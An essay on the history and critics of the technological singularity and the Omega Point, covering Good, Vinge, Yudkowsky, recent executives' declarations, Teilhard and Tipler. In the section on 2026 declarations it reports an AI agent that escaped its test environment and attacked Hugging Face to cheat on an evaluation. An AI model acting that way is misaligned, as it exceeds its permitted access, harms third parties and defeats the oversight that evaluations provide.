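# The technological singularity and the Omega Point: how machines are supposed to outgrow human power, and why critics doubt it

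## What the singularity is said to be, and its many names

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which self-reinforcing technical progress makes machines more capable and more powerful than human society. People who expect it say that human affairs after that point can't be foreseen and can't continue as before. Most of them think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about, though some have also suggested enhanced human brains or people closely linked to computers. The idea began as a remark in conversation in the 1950s and became an argument about machines that design machines in the 1960s. From the 1980s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it the name and dramatic form that most readers know. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close. How far they are right depends on what they mean by the word,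 which people have used for quite different things.

### From a remark to a forecast

John von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped lay the basis of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Both, Ulam wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

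That sentence is the only record of the remark. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and he did not mention a mechanism, a date or a machine. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's separate fear that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science. In a letter of December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the memoir as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes, so it would be unwise to read too much into the exact wording. Still, both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term. In complex analysis it means a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, and so does not approach any single value or infinity. On that reading, the remark is about a future that nobody can extrapolate to, rather than a curve that shoots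 upwards. But Ulam may have meant it only as a figure of speech.

The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the idea. Good (1962) began with the modest goal of building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage, he thought, there would be "an explosive development in science".

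The version usually quoted came a few years later, in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965 from the copyright of the volume. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought of the machine as a rescue. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and the danger appears only in the proviso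 about docility.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, which matters later, when people start to ask whether the singularity has happened. The definition requires a machine to surpass any man, however clever, at all intellectual activities. A machine that beat every living mathematician but could not run a small business would not qualify. But his argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. A system that surpassed people at designing AI and was mediocre at everything else could start the same explosion, if such an explosion is possible.

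Vinge, who was a mathematician as well as a novelist, joined the word to Good's argument. In a short magazine essay of 1983 he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes the essay's central image: human history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (Sergiu Klainerman is a sceptic about all this, and also a mathematician who has spent years on the stability of black holes.)

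Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He used an analogy with evolution to argue that progress would suddenly speed up. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be as large a jump again, and they would also work on creating more intelligent minds, each arriving after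 a shorter wait than the last.

Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In Vinge's view, Good had recognized that machine intelligence could run away but had not pursued the worst consequences. A machine of the kind Good described would be no more a tool of humankind "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

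Vinge supports the claim that nobody can predict anything past this point with the experience of science-fiction writers, who found "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate with care, but that is evidence only about writers. His better reason is a distinction between two sorts of superhuman mind. He calls a mind weakly superhuman if it is of human quality but runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, and he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If people stand to strongly superhuman minds as dogs stand to people, detailed forecasts of what those minds will do look hopeless.

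Vinge still discusses what might happen after the singularity, including human extinction and the uses that superhuman minds might have for machines of merely human ability. He also says that people are free to set the initial conditions, as someone might choose how to start an avalanche. Advice of that kind makes sense only if some present choices lead to good outcomes more reliably than others. So his considered view must be that people lose the detail but keep some broad expectations, which is more defensible than the slogan about discarding all models.

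### Five steps

Put together from these texts and the later literature, the full claim has five steps.

1. Computing power keeps rising, until machines have at least as much of it as a human brain.
2. Machines come to improve machines. AI systems do a growing share of the work of making more capable AI systems, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement.
3. The improvement runs away. Each round makes the next one faster or larger, and the end product is superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
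4. The resulting intelligence gives its owner, or itself, power over human society.
5. Nobody can stop any of this.

The sentence in Ulam's memoir states none of these claims outright and mentions only acceleration and a break. Good argues for machines that design machines and for the runaway, and expresses a hope about power. Vinge makes all five claims, and states the last in its bluntest form, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasons that any government that forbids an advance in automation leaves its rivals to make it first.

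A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. They might expect AI systems to speed up AI research but think the speed-up will fade, or expect superintelligence but doubt that intelligence alone is enough to control armies, factories or voters. The rise in computing power is perhaps less essential than it looks, because once it has made the process possible, better designs might continue it on existing hardware. Vinge thought the process was most likely to fail at an early step. If the sceptics about machine minds were right, he wrote, people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing in them would ever have "woken up". He thought this would seem like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

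### Three kinds of growth

Whether an improvement "runs away" depends on the shape of its growth curve. The easiest way to tell the shapes apart is to track the doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and 1,024 times as large after twenty. The quantity is finite on every date, and no date is special, because past growth looks equally gradual and future growth equally steep from any point on the curve.

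In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose the first doubling takes eight years, the second four, the third two, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. These times add up to sixteen years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year sixteen, when the formula gives no finite answer. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. A shrinking doubling time does not always produce one. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity stays finite on every date.

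Logistic growth, the S-curve, approaches a ceiling, and its doubling time lengthens on the way. If the early doubling time is again two years, the quantity takes about 2.4 years to grow from an eighth of the ceiling to a quarter, and about 3.2 years to grow from a quarter to a half. After that it never doubles again. Far below the ceiling, logistic and exponential curves are almost the same, so a long record of steady doublings is not enough to determine which curve a quantity is following.

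A mathematical singularity and the technological singularity are easy to confuse. No real stock of machines becomes infinite, so a model that gives infinity in some future year has stopped being true by then. The real quantity may level off just above its present level or at one beyond anyone's comprehension. The technological singularity doesn't require an infinity, since machines that improved exponentially, at a constant rate, could still overtake human society one day. Vinge writes loosely of "an exponential runaway", but successors that arrive on ever shorter timescales would make growth faster than exponential. Others have been no more consistent, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, lists exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic versions among those in circulation.

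### The names

Several other words compete with "singularity". Each rests on an image, and the images commit the people who use them to different things.

| Name | Image behind it | What it commits the user to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | A point where equations stop giving usable answers | A break after which old forecasts fail | What causes the break |
| Event horizon | The surface around a black hole that nothing can recross | A point of no return | Whether anyone notices the crossing |
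| Intelligence explosion | A chain reaction | Machines that design better machines, with each success leading to more | Where the reaction stops, and who can foresee the result |
| Infinity point | A curve that reaches infinity on a finite date | Hyperbolic growth in a particular model | What happens when the model fails |
| The Spike | A graph that turns almost vertical | Very steep change and a barrier to forecasting | The cause, and the exact shape of the curve |
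| Takeoff | A craft leaving the ground | A passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence | How fast, unless the user adds "hard" or "soft" |
| Foom | The sound of something suddenly expanding | A hard takeoff | Whether self-improvement is what drives it |

In general relativity, the singularity is the place at the centre of a black hole where the equations give infinite curvature and the theory stops making predictions. The event horizon is the surface further out from which no light or matter can return, so nobody outside can see past it. Vinge's image of an opaque wall therefore describes the horizon rather than the singularity. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing in particular while crossing the horizon, unlike at the singularity, so the horizon also suits the view that the decisive moment has passed with little disturbance.

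"Intelligence explosion" is the most specific of the common terms because it includes a mechanism, machines designing better machines, but people also use it more loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, use it for any chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond biological humanity as a whole. That definition would cover a case in which human engineers did all the designing. They also treat "technological singularity" as a synonym. They list several forerunners, including Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1985 wrote of an "infinity point", by which he meant a literal date in a model. "The Spike" comes from the Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose 1997 book of that name describes a curve so steep that nobody can confidently anticipate the technology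 on the other side. The Omega Point, the final state of unified consciousness in the writings of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, is an older, religious idea that people often attach to the singularity, though it doesn't require machines that design other machines.

Researchers use the word "takeoff" most in their arguments, but its adjectives can mislead. A hard takeoff is quick and sudden and a soft one is gradual, though AISafety.info points out that speed and suddenness are different properties. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, meaning a continuous one that ends in hyperbolic growth, and he also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. People mostly associate the word "foom" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump inside one self-improving system,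 while Hanson expected more gradual change spread across many systems. Both expected very fast change in the end. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement gets going, so there could be a foom without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) had earlier tried to sort out the confusion over the word "singularity" by dividing talk about it into three schools. He gave each school a core claim, which he found reasonable, and a strong claim, which goes much further.

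The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

Vinge heads the event-horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future with better brains will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future will be absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move, so you would have to be superhuman to know what a superhuman mind would do.

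The third school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, predicts an intelligence explosion. Minds make technology, and if technology makes better minds, the result is a feedback loop. In the strong version, called "FOOM", each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission.

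Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecaster contradicts the strong event horizon, because he claims to know what minds cleverer than his own will do. He also contradicts the strong explosion, because progress would no longer keep to its old timetable once minds as fast as transistors were producing it. Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, which is between the strong explosion and the strong event horizon. Anyone who predicts that the ascent will reach superintelligence before physical limits stop it is predicting events that are supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

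The division into three schools works well, with two reservations. First, the Deep Blue argument does not fully support its strong claim. A weak player who cannot predict the machine's next move can still predict with great confidence that the machine will win, so it is possible to know the outcome without knowing a clever agent's methods. Second, Vinge does not belong to just one school. His 1993 paper combines all three, taking its date from the trend in computer hardware, its mechanism from Good and its conclusion from the failure of models. The mixture Yudkowsky calls "Singularity paste" therefore existed to some extent from the beginning.

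Yudkowsky also asks that a thesis have premises and a conclusion, not only a definition. The Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, which on a logistic curve is the midpoint. He asks what would follow from reaching that point, and apparently not much would. It is useful to ask the same question of people who have recently said that the singularity is here.

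### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend have largely stopped using the word "singularity", but people who run AI companies have taken it up again. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, said in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". Klainerman sets this remark beside a bolder one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that June.

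Altman (2025) opens the short essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and adds that so far it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He argues that scientists already report being two or three times as productive with AI, and that they can use AI to do AI research faster. He concedes that this isn't the same as a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes other feedback loops, in which money earned with AI pays for more data centres and robots may soon build other robots. He predicts that people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, and that living through it all will feel "impressive but manageable".

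Altman's image of an event horizon does not fit his forecast. An event horizon is a particular place, but he describes exponential progress, in which no point is special. He writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve", which is true at every point on an exponential, in 1995 as much as in 2025. If progress is simply exponential, there was no horizon to pass. He also tells the reader a good deal about the next decade, which a horizon should hide. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media over his claim and suggested that new research might support him. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

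In 2026 the declarations multiplied. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Semafor that, on his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in". He seems to be of two minds, since being in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. He told Axios that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). A few weeks later he said that ten years from now people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the singularity as a personal difficulty that May, asking in his newsletter, "how do I get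 my mind right with living through the singularity?" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). In October he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in late July. "This is the moment." Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X at about the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

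News outlets then explained Altman's claim in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in *Fortune*, defined the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined it as the moment when AI gets better than humans at "generating results". Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought that by this definition it might well have arrived, because AI models had solved mathematical problems that people could not. That achievement is real and important, but the definition is weak because a single field is enough to satisfy it, as chess was for computers in the 1990s.

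The declarations don't meet the older definitions of Ulam, Good or Vinge. Ulam's requires an end to human affairs as we know them, but these are continuing, and Altman expects most of them to go on. Good's requires a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and nobody in this group claims to have built one. Altman wrote in 2025 only that humanity was close to superintelligence, and Hassabis is still waiting for AGI, which is a lesser milestone. Vinge's requires superhuman minds and the collapse of forecasting, but the group claims neither and still publishes forecasts. The declarations do fit the core claim of the accelerating-change school, that progress is fast and getting faster. That claim is serious and may be true, but it includes no threshold that could show the singularity is happening "now".

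The best argument for the declarations rests on Good's loop. If AI systems already do part of the work of making better AI systems, then the second of the five steps has started, and how far it has gone can be measured. Some critics answer a different claim, that AI can already improve itself without people. University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports experts who say we are not in the singularity, because AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. Klainerman also takes the event horizon to mean the arrival of a system that improves itself autonomously. He grants that one existing program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on benchmarks, but he finds that such systems "do not come close" to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The larval self-improvement Altman describes still depends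 on people, and he never claimed otherwise. The two sides may therefore agree about most of the facts and disagree about whether a loop that includes humans should be called a singularity.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, set a different test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would involve both losing control of the AI and the AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. In his view, the Hugging Face attack showed no sign of the second. The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, though by means nobody had foreseen, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. That seems right as far as it goes, though the incident was always better evidence about control than about self-improvement. It is also hard to say what would count against Altman's gradual version because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation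 begins while daily life looks normal, any new capability can count as another sign that it has begun.

Vinge expected the singularity to loom larger over human affairs as it approached, "till the notion becomes a commonplace". Machines would take over higher and higher kinds of work, and the event itself might still come as a great surprise. The declarations of 2025 and 2026 fit this run-up much better than they fit the singularity itself. They are weak evidence even for the run-up, because the people making them sell AI and because talk of the singularity had become fashionable before. Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, written during an earlier round of excitement about generative AI, noted that the debate comes in waves.

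## The Omega Point and the charge that the singularity is a religious idea

People who call the singularity a religious idea often have an older idea in mind, the Omega Point. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), who invented it, was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who shared in the discovery of the Peking Man fossils. He wrote his main account of the idea in Peking between 1938 and 1940. His superiors forbade him to publish, so the book came out only after his death and became a bestseller in France. In the 1980s and 1990s the physicist Frank Tipler turned the Omega Point into a claim about computers at the end of the universe.

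### From atoms to Omega

Teilhard de Chardin (1955), in *The Phenomenon of Man*, reasons from people back to atoms. Everyone knows from their own case that people have an inner life, and he thinks that nature never confines a property to one place. His example is radium. Physicists learned that every body radiates because they took radium seriously instead of dismissing it as an abnormal substance. He concludes that all matter likewise has a "within" as well as the "without" that physics measures, though in a molecule the within is far too faint to detect.

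Teilhard then compares living things and finds that the more conscious ones always have more complex bodies. He calls this the law of complexity and consciousness. In his account, the universe began as a vast number of very simple particles with almost no inner life, and it moves towards fewer, more intricate groupings with more inner life, such as cells, then animals, then animals with large brains. Physical energy runs down into heat, but he adds a second, "radial" kind of energy that builds up with complexity and does not run down. In human beings consciousness becomes able to examine itself, which he treats as a change of state, like water turning to vapour.

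Human thought then forms a new layer around the planet, the noosphere, on top of the layer of living things. People pass on discoveries by teaching, so knowledge accumulates even though bodies hardly change. Teilhard suspects that the individual brain may have reached its limit, but he expects minds joined together to go much further. Julian Huxley, the evolutionary biologist who wrote the introduction for English readers, explains that thought would spread thinly over an unlimited surface, but on a closed sphere like the Earth ideas have to meet. Population growth and better communications therefore press people into a single web of thought.

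Layers that fold inwards must meet somewhere, and Teilhard calls that point Omega. In his view, union makes the parts more distinct, as it does with the cells of a body, so each person would be most fully a person in Omega rather than dissolving into a blend.

Teilhard argues that Omega, besides being the end of a trend, must already exist, for two reasons. The first is that only love can join people without crushing them, and love needs an object that exists at the same time as the lover. The second is that people could not go on striving if they thought that everything they built would perish with the Earth. He concludes that Omega must be present, permanent and independent of the physical world. He predicts that at the end the joined mind of humanity will leave its "material matrix" and rest on "God-Omega", either in peace or after a last split between those who accept Omega and those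 who refuse it. He acknowledges that he would never have ventured the hypothesis if he had not found its model in his Christian faith.

Some steps in this argument are much weaker than others. Teilhard plausibly observes that animals with complex nervous systems have richer minds, but he concludes that Omega already exists because people need it. He reasons the same way about human extinction. He grants that a comet or a war could end humanity early, but says he has "higher reasons for being sure" it won't happen, because a universe that produced thought and then lost it would be absurd.

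### Medawar's review and the replies

Towers, in *Teilhard de Chardin*, doubted that any book by a Catholic priest had ever received such tributes from British newspapers as the English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, which one paper called possibly the book of the century. Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed it for the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961. In his review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, Medawar called the greater part of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". He excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had first taken great pains to deceive himself.

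Medawar mocks Teilhard, but he also raises serious objections. Teilhard uses words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors, yet treats them as if they kept their meanings from physics. He says that complexity increases in geometrical progression, although nobody has a scale for measuring it. Medawar thinks one idea is worth keeping, that evolution often makes living things more ordered or integrated. He thinks "radial energy" could be restated as information content in the engineers' sense, since a fertilised human egg carries richer instructions than a bacterium. But he considers it a mere conceit to equate information with consciousness, or to measure one by the other. He also denies that evolution has a main track. Teilhard identifies one by following nervous systems, and sets plants aside because they have none.

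The replies mostly defended the man and his ambition. In *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer* (1962), the Cambridge theologian Charles Raven presented Teilhard's work as a major step in reconciling science with faith. A reviewer wrote that Raven dealt gently with most of the critics but took deep offence at Medawar, probably because Medawar refused to take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky gave a better answer in *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967), where he proposed reading Teilhard's book as metaphysics, theology and poetry as well as science.

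Dobzhansky's reading answers the complaint about metaphor, but it contradicts Teilhard's claim to have written "purely and simply" a scientific treatise. It also doesn't restore the idea that evolution has a main track. Huxley, a friendly reader, had already suggested that complexity is a precondition of mind rather than its cause, and that Omega might be a new state of humanity but not the last one. If he was right on both points, human thought is not guaranteed to converge on anything.

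### Tipler's endless computation

Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow adopted the name "Omega Point" in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). They speculated that once intelligent information-processing has arisen in the universe, it never dies out. Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) explains how that could be so without assuming, as Teilhard did, that atoms have an inner life. Tipler regards a mind as a program and holds that life continues as long as such programs run. His theory therefore requires a universe that allows unlimited computation.

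He starts with a universe that stops expanding and falls back into a final crunch. Humanity's descendants, who may be machines, must spread through all of it long before the crunch, because they will have to steer the collapse. Space shrinks faster in some directions than in others, so radiation from the fast-shrinking directions is hotter. This temperature difference can drive an engine, and gravity keeps making the difference larger, so the supply of energy grows without limit as the end approaches.

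Heat is also an obstacle, since each step of a computation takes more energy at a higher temperature, but in Tipler's model the available energy grows faster than the energy each step needs. In the simplest version, each time the average width of the universe halves, the temperature doubles and the available energy becomes eight times as large, so computers can do about four times as much. Each halving takes seven-eighths of the remaining time, so infinitely many halvings fit in before a fixed date, as with the shrinking doubling times of hyperbolic growth. Minds running on these computers would have endless experience in a time that an ordinary clock would measure as finite. Tipler treats this mathematical singularity as a real event, not as a sign that his model has failed.

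The computers must also stay in contact with one another. In most collapsing universes, distant regions lose contact because light no longer has time to travel between them. Tipler relies on the collapse being chaotic, so that small nudges have large effects. Life would use such nudges to squeeze space along one direction after another, so that light could keep crossing it until the end. All histories would then finish at the same point on the boundary of space and time. Tipler calls this the Omega Point and identifies it with God.

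Tipler's argument for resurrection starts from the finite number of physical states a human body can have, which he puts at no more than 10 to the power of 10<sup>45</sup>. A computer without limits could therefore simulate every possible human being, including everyone who has ever lived, and Tipler holds that an exact simulation of a person is that person. He expects the minds near the end of the universe to be benevolent, and the simulations would take a vanishingly small share of their resources.

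### What happened to the theory

The cosmologist George Ellis, who is religious, reviewed the book in *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". That description is fairer to some parts of the book than to others. The energy calculation uses ordinary relativity, but extends it to temperatures far higher than any at which anyone has tested physics. No atom could survive at those temperatures, so the hardware would have to consist of something nobody can yet describe. The resurrection has other problems. A machine that simulates every possible person can't determine which of them actually lived, and computing can't settle whether a perfect copy of a dead woman is that woman.

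In 1998 two teams of astronomers who had measured distant exploding stars reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it keeps accelerating, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's source of energy will never appear. Tipler replied that the acceleration must be temporary. He suggested that advanced life would convert matter into energy on a vast scale, which would cancel the energy of empty space that drives the acceleration, so that gravity could still make the universe collapse.

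Nobody has observed an effect of this kind. Recollapse was also supposed to explain how life could last for ever, whereas the reply makes the survival of life the cause of the recollapse. Tipler claims that the laws of physics would contradict one another unless observers survived to the end, but few physicists agree with him. In 2025 a paper in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* argued that the expansion is already slowing. If that is right, a collapse becomes possible again. But the expansion could slow for ever without reversing, and Tipler's theory needs a very particular kind of collapse, guided by living beings.

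Tipler's best-known supporter was David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, who ended *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) with the Omega Point cosmology. Deutsch wanted it to support the principle that the laws of physics allow a universal machine that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a machine needs unlimited running time and memory, and Tipler's universe could supply them. Deutsch left out the theology. He also doubted that anyone could know what minds near the end would want, so he did not accept Tipler's claim that they would resurrect the dead. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he accepted that the universe's accelerating expansion had ruled out the Omega Point models, and looked for other ways in which knowledge might grow without limit.

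### How Omega differs from the singularity

The two versions of Omega share a name with each other and rather little with the singularity.

| | Teilhard's Omega | Tipler's Omega | The singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What converges | Human minds, each still distinct | The whole universe, with the life and computers in it | Nothing has to; machine ability pulls away from human ability |
| What drives it | Rising complexity, crowding on a closed planet, and the attraction of Omega itself | Gravity, steered by intelligent life | Machines that help to make better machines |
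| Goal or by-product | The goal of evolution | Something life must work for in order to survive | Largely a by-product of research and competition, though some companies now aim at it |
| When | After an "immense period" of geological time | Billions of years from now at the earliest | Within decades, or already, according to those who expect it |

The most important difference between the two accounts is what drives the process. In Teilhard's account, the end of history draws earlier events towards it, so he can be confident that nothing will go fatally wrong on the way. In Good's argument, each machine causes the next, and an intelligence explosion can occur without anyone wanting it. This chain of causes can break at any point, and its outcome may be good or bad.

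The two ideas still became linked, mainly through readers of Ray Kurzweil. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity in 2045, predicts that intelligence will eventually spread from Earth through the universe, and says that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God". Steinhart's *Teilhard de Chardin & Transhumanism* (2008) then called Teilhard "almost surely the first" to discuss an acceleration of technology towards a singularity. That description is generous. Teilhard does foresee faster progress and deliberate changes to human heredity, but *The Phenomenon of Man* describes improvement in the collective thought of human beings, not machines that design their successors.

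The Christian Transhumanist Association goes further, saying that Teilhard de Chardin imagined life might leave the planet in a beam of light after the Omega Point and colonise the universe. In his main book, he mentions travel to other inhabited planets but considers it too improbable to dwell on, and he expects the noosphere to close in on itself on Earth. His vagueness makes such readings easy. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reprints part of a review in which Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, complained that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm.

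### "The Rapture for nerds"

Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) jokingly called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase usually quoted as "rapture of the nerds". In 2005 the *Boston Globe* columnist Alex Beam compared Kurzweil's forecast with the Rapture. The philosopher John Gray argues in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern revolutionary movements took over the Christian belief in a final event that remakes the world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) he treats Kurzweil's singularity as a late example of the hope that science will defeat death. *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, traces the idea that human beings can become God or godlike from St Paul and Luther through Hegel to Kurzweil.

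This religious ancestry fits some writers much better than others. Tipler and Kurzweil talk about God themselves. Good thought human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, which makes the machine a kind of saviour, but his argument for the intelligence explosion concerns what a designer of machines can do. Vinge doesn't promise anyone salvation. His superhuman minds might wipe out humanity, and they don't reward faith or good conduct. Without a judge, a moral order or the rescue of the faithful, his singularity shares little more with the Christian end-time than the idea of an approaching event that changes everything and that nobody can see past. The prospect of nuclear war in 1960 also fit that description, and it was based on real missiles.

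Even proof that the forecast came from religious ideas would not make it false. Cabinet (2017) claims that Kurzweil's attempt to keep to fact rather than faith fails because his future overlaps almost exactly with Teilhard's. But two people can reach similar conclusions when only one of them has good reasons. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single primeval atom, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that theories of this kind owed their appeal to Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected radiation left over from a hot early universe, which decided the matter for most cosmologists, regardless of Lemaître's priesthood. Tipler was open about his religious conclusions from the start, but it was a measurement of exploding stars that damaged his theory.

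The objection is more useful as a warning about motive. Notes on *The Phenomenon of Man* quote the biologist Jacques Monod, who thought that religions, most philosophies and even part of science show people trying desperately to deny that they exist by accident. Someone who wants to matter to the universe, or to escape death, may accept thin evidence for a theory that offers either. If fear of death shapes the forecasts, people should tend to place the singularity just inside their own expected lifetimes. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for that pattern in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and did not find it. More than a third of the predictions were for roughly fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, which seems to have less to do with mortality than with a habit of choosing dates that are soon enough to be interesting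 but distant enough to be safe.

Also, wishful thinking explains only the hopeful forecasts, and many people who expect superintelligence expect it to go badly. They may still enjoy thinking that they live at the turning point of history. Critics have motives too, since anyone who wants the human mind to be unique has a reason to dismiss machines that might match it.

The comparison with religion is fair when a writer uses a conclusion to rule out whatever counts against it. Teilhard called success "the only acceptable assumption". Tipler declared the acceleration of the universe's expansion temporary because his theory required it. A forecaster who postpones the singularity whenever a predicted date passes does much the same. The charge is much weaker against a forecaster who says in advance what would count as failure, as Vinge did when he described how hardware performance would look if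 the sceptics were right.

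## The argument from growing computing power

The first of the five steps is that computing power keeps rising until machines have at least as much of it as a human brain. Proponents argue for this by extrapolation. They plot how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys each year, estimate how much calculation a brain does, and extend the line until it reaches that level. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew the best-known versions of this graph. Kurzweil also argued that the line should keep rising because of a "law of accelerating returns", which he applies to both biological and technological evolution.

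### A century of cheaper calculation

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years, which is the rate most people now mean by Moore's law. Strictly, the law covers only the number of transistors on a chip. But for decades smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so people came to use "Moore's law" as shorthand for better computers in general.

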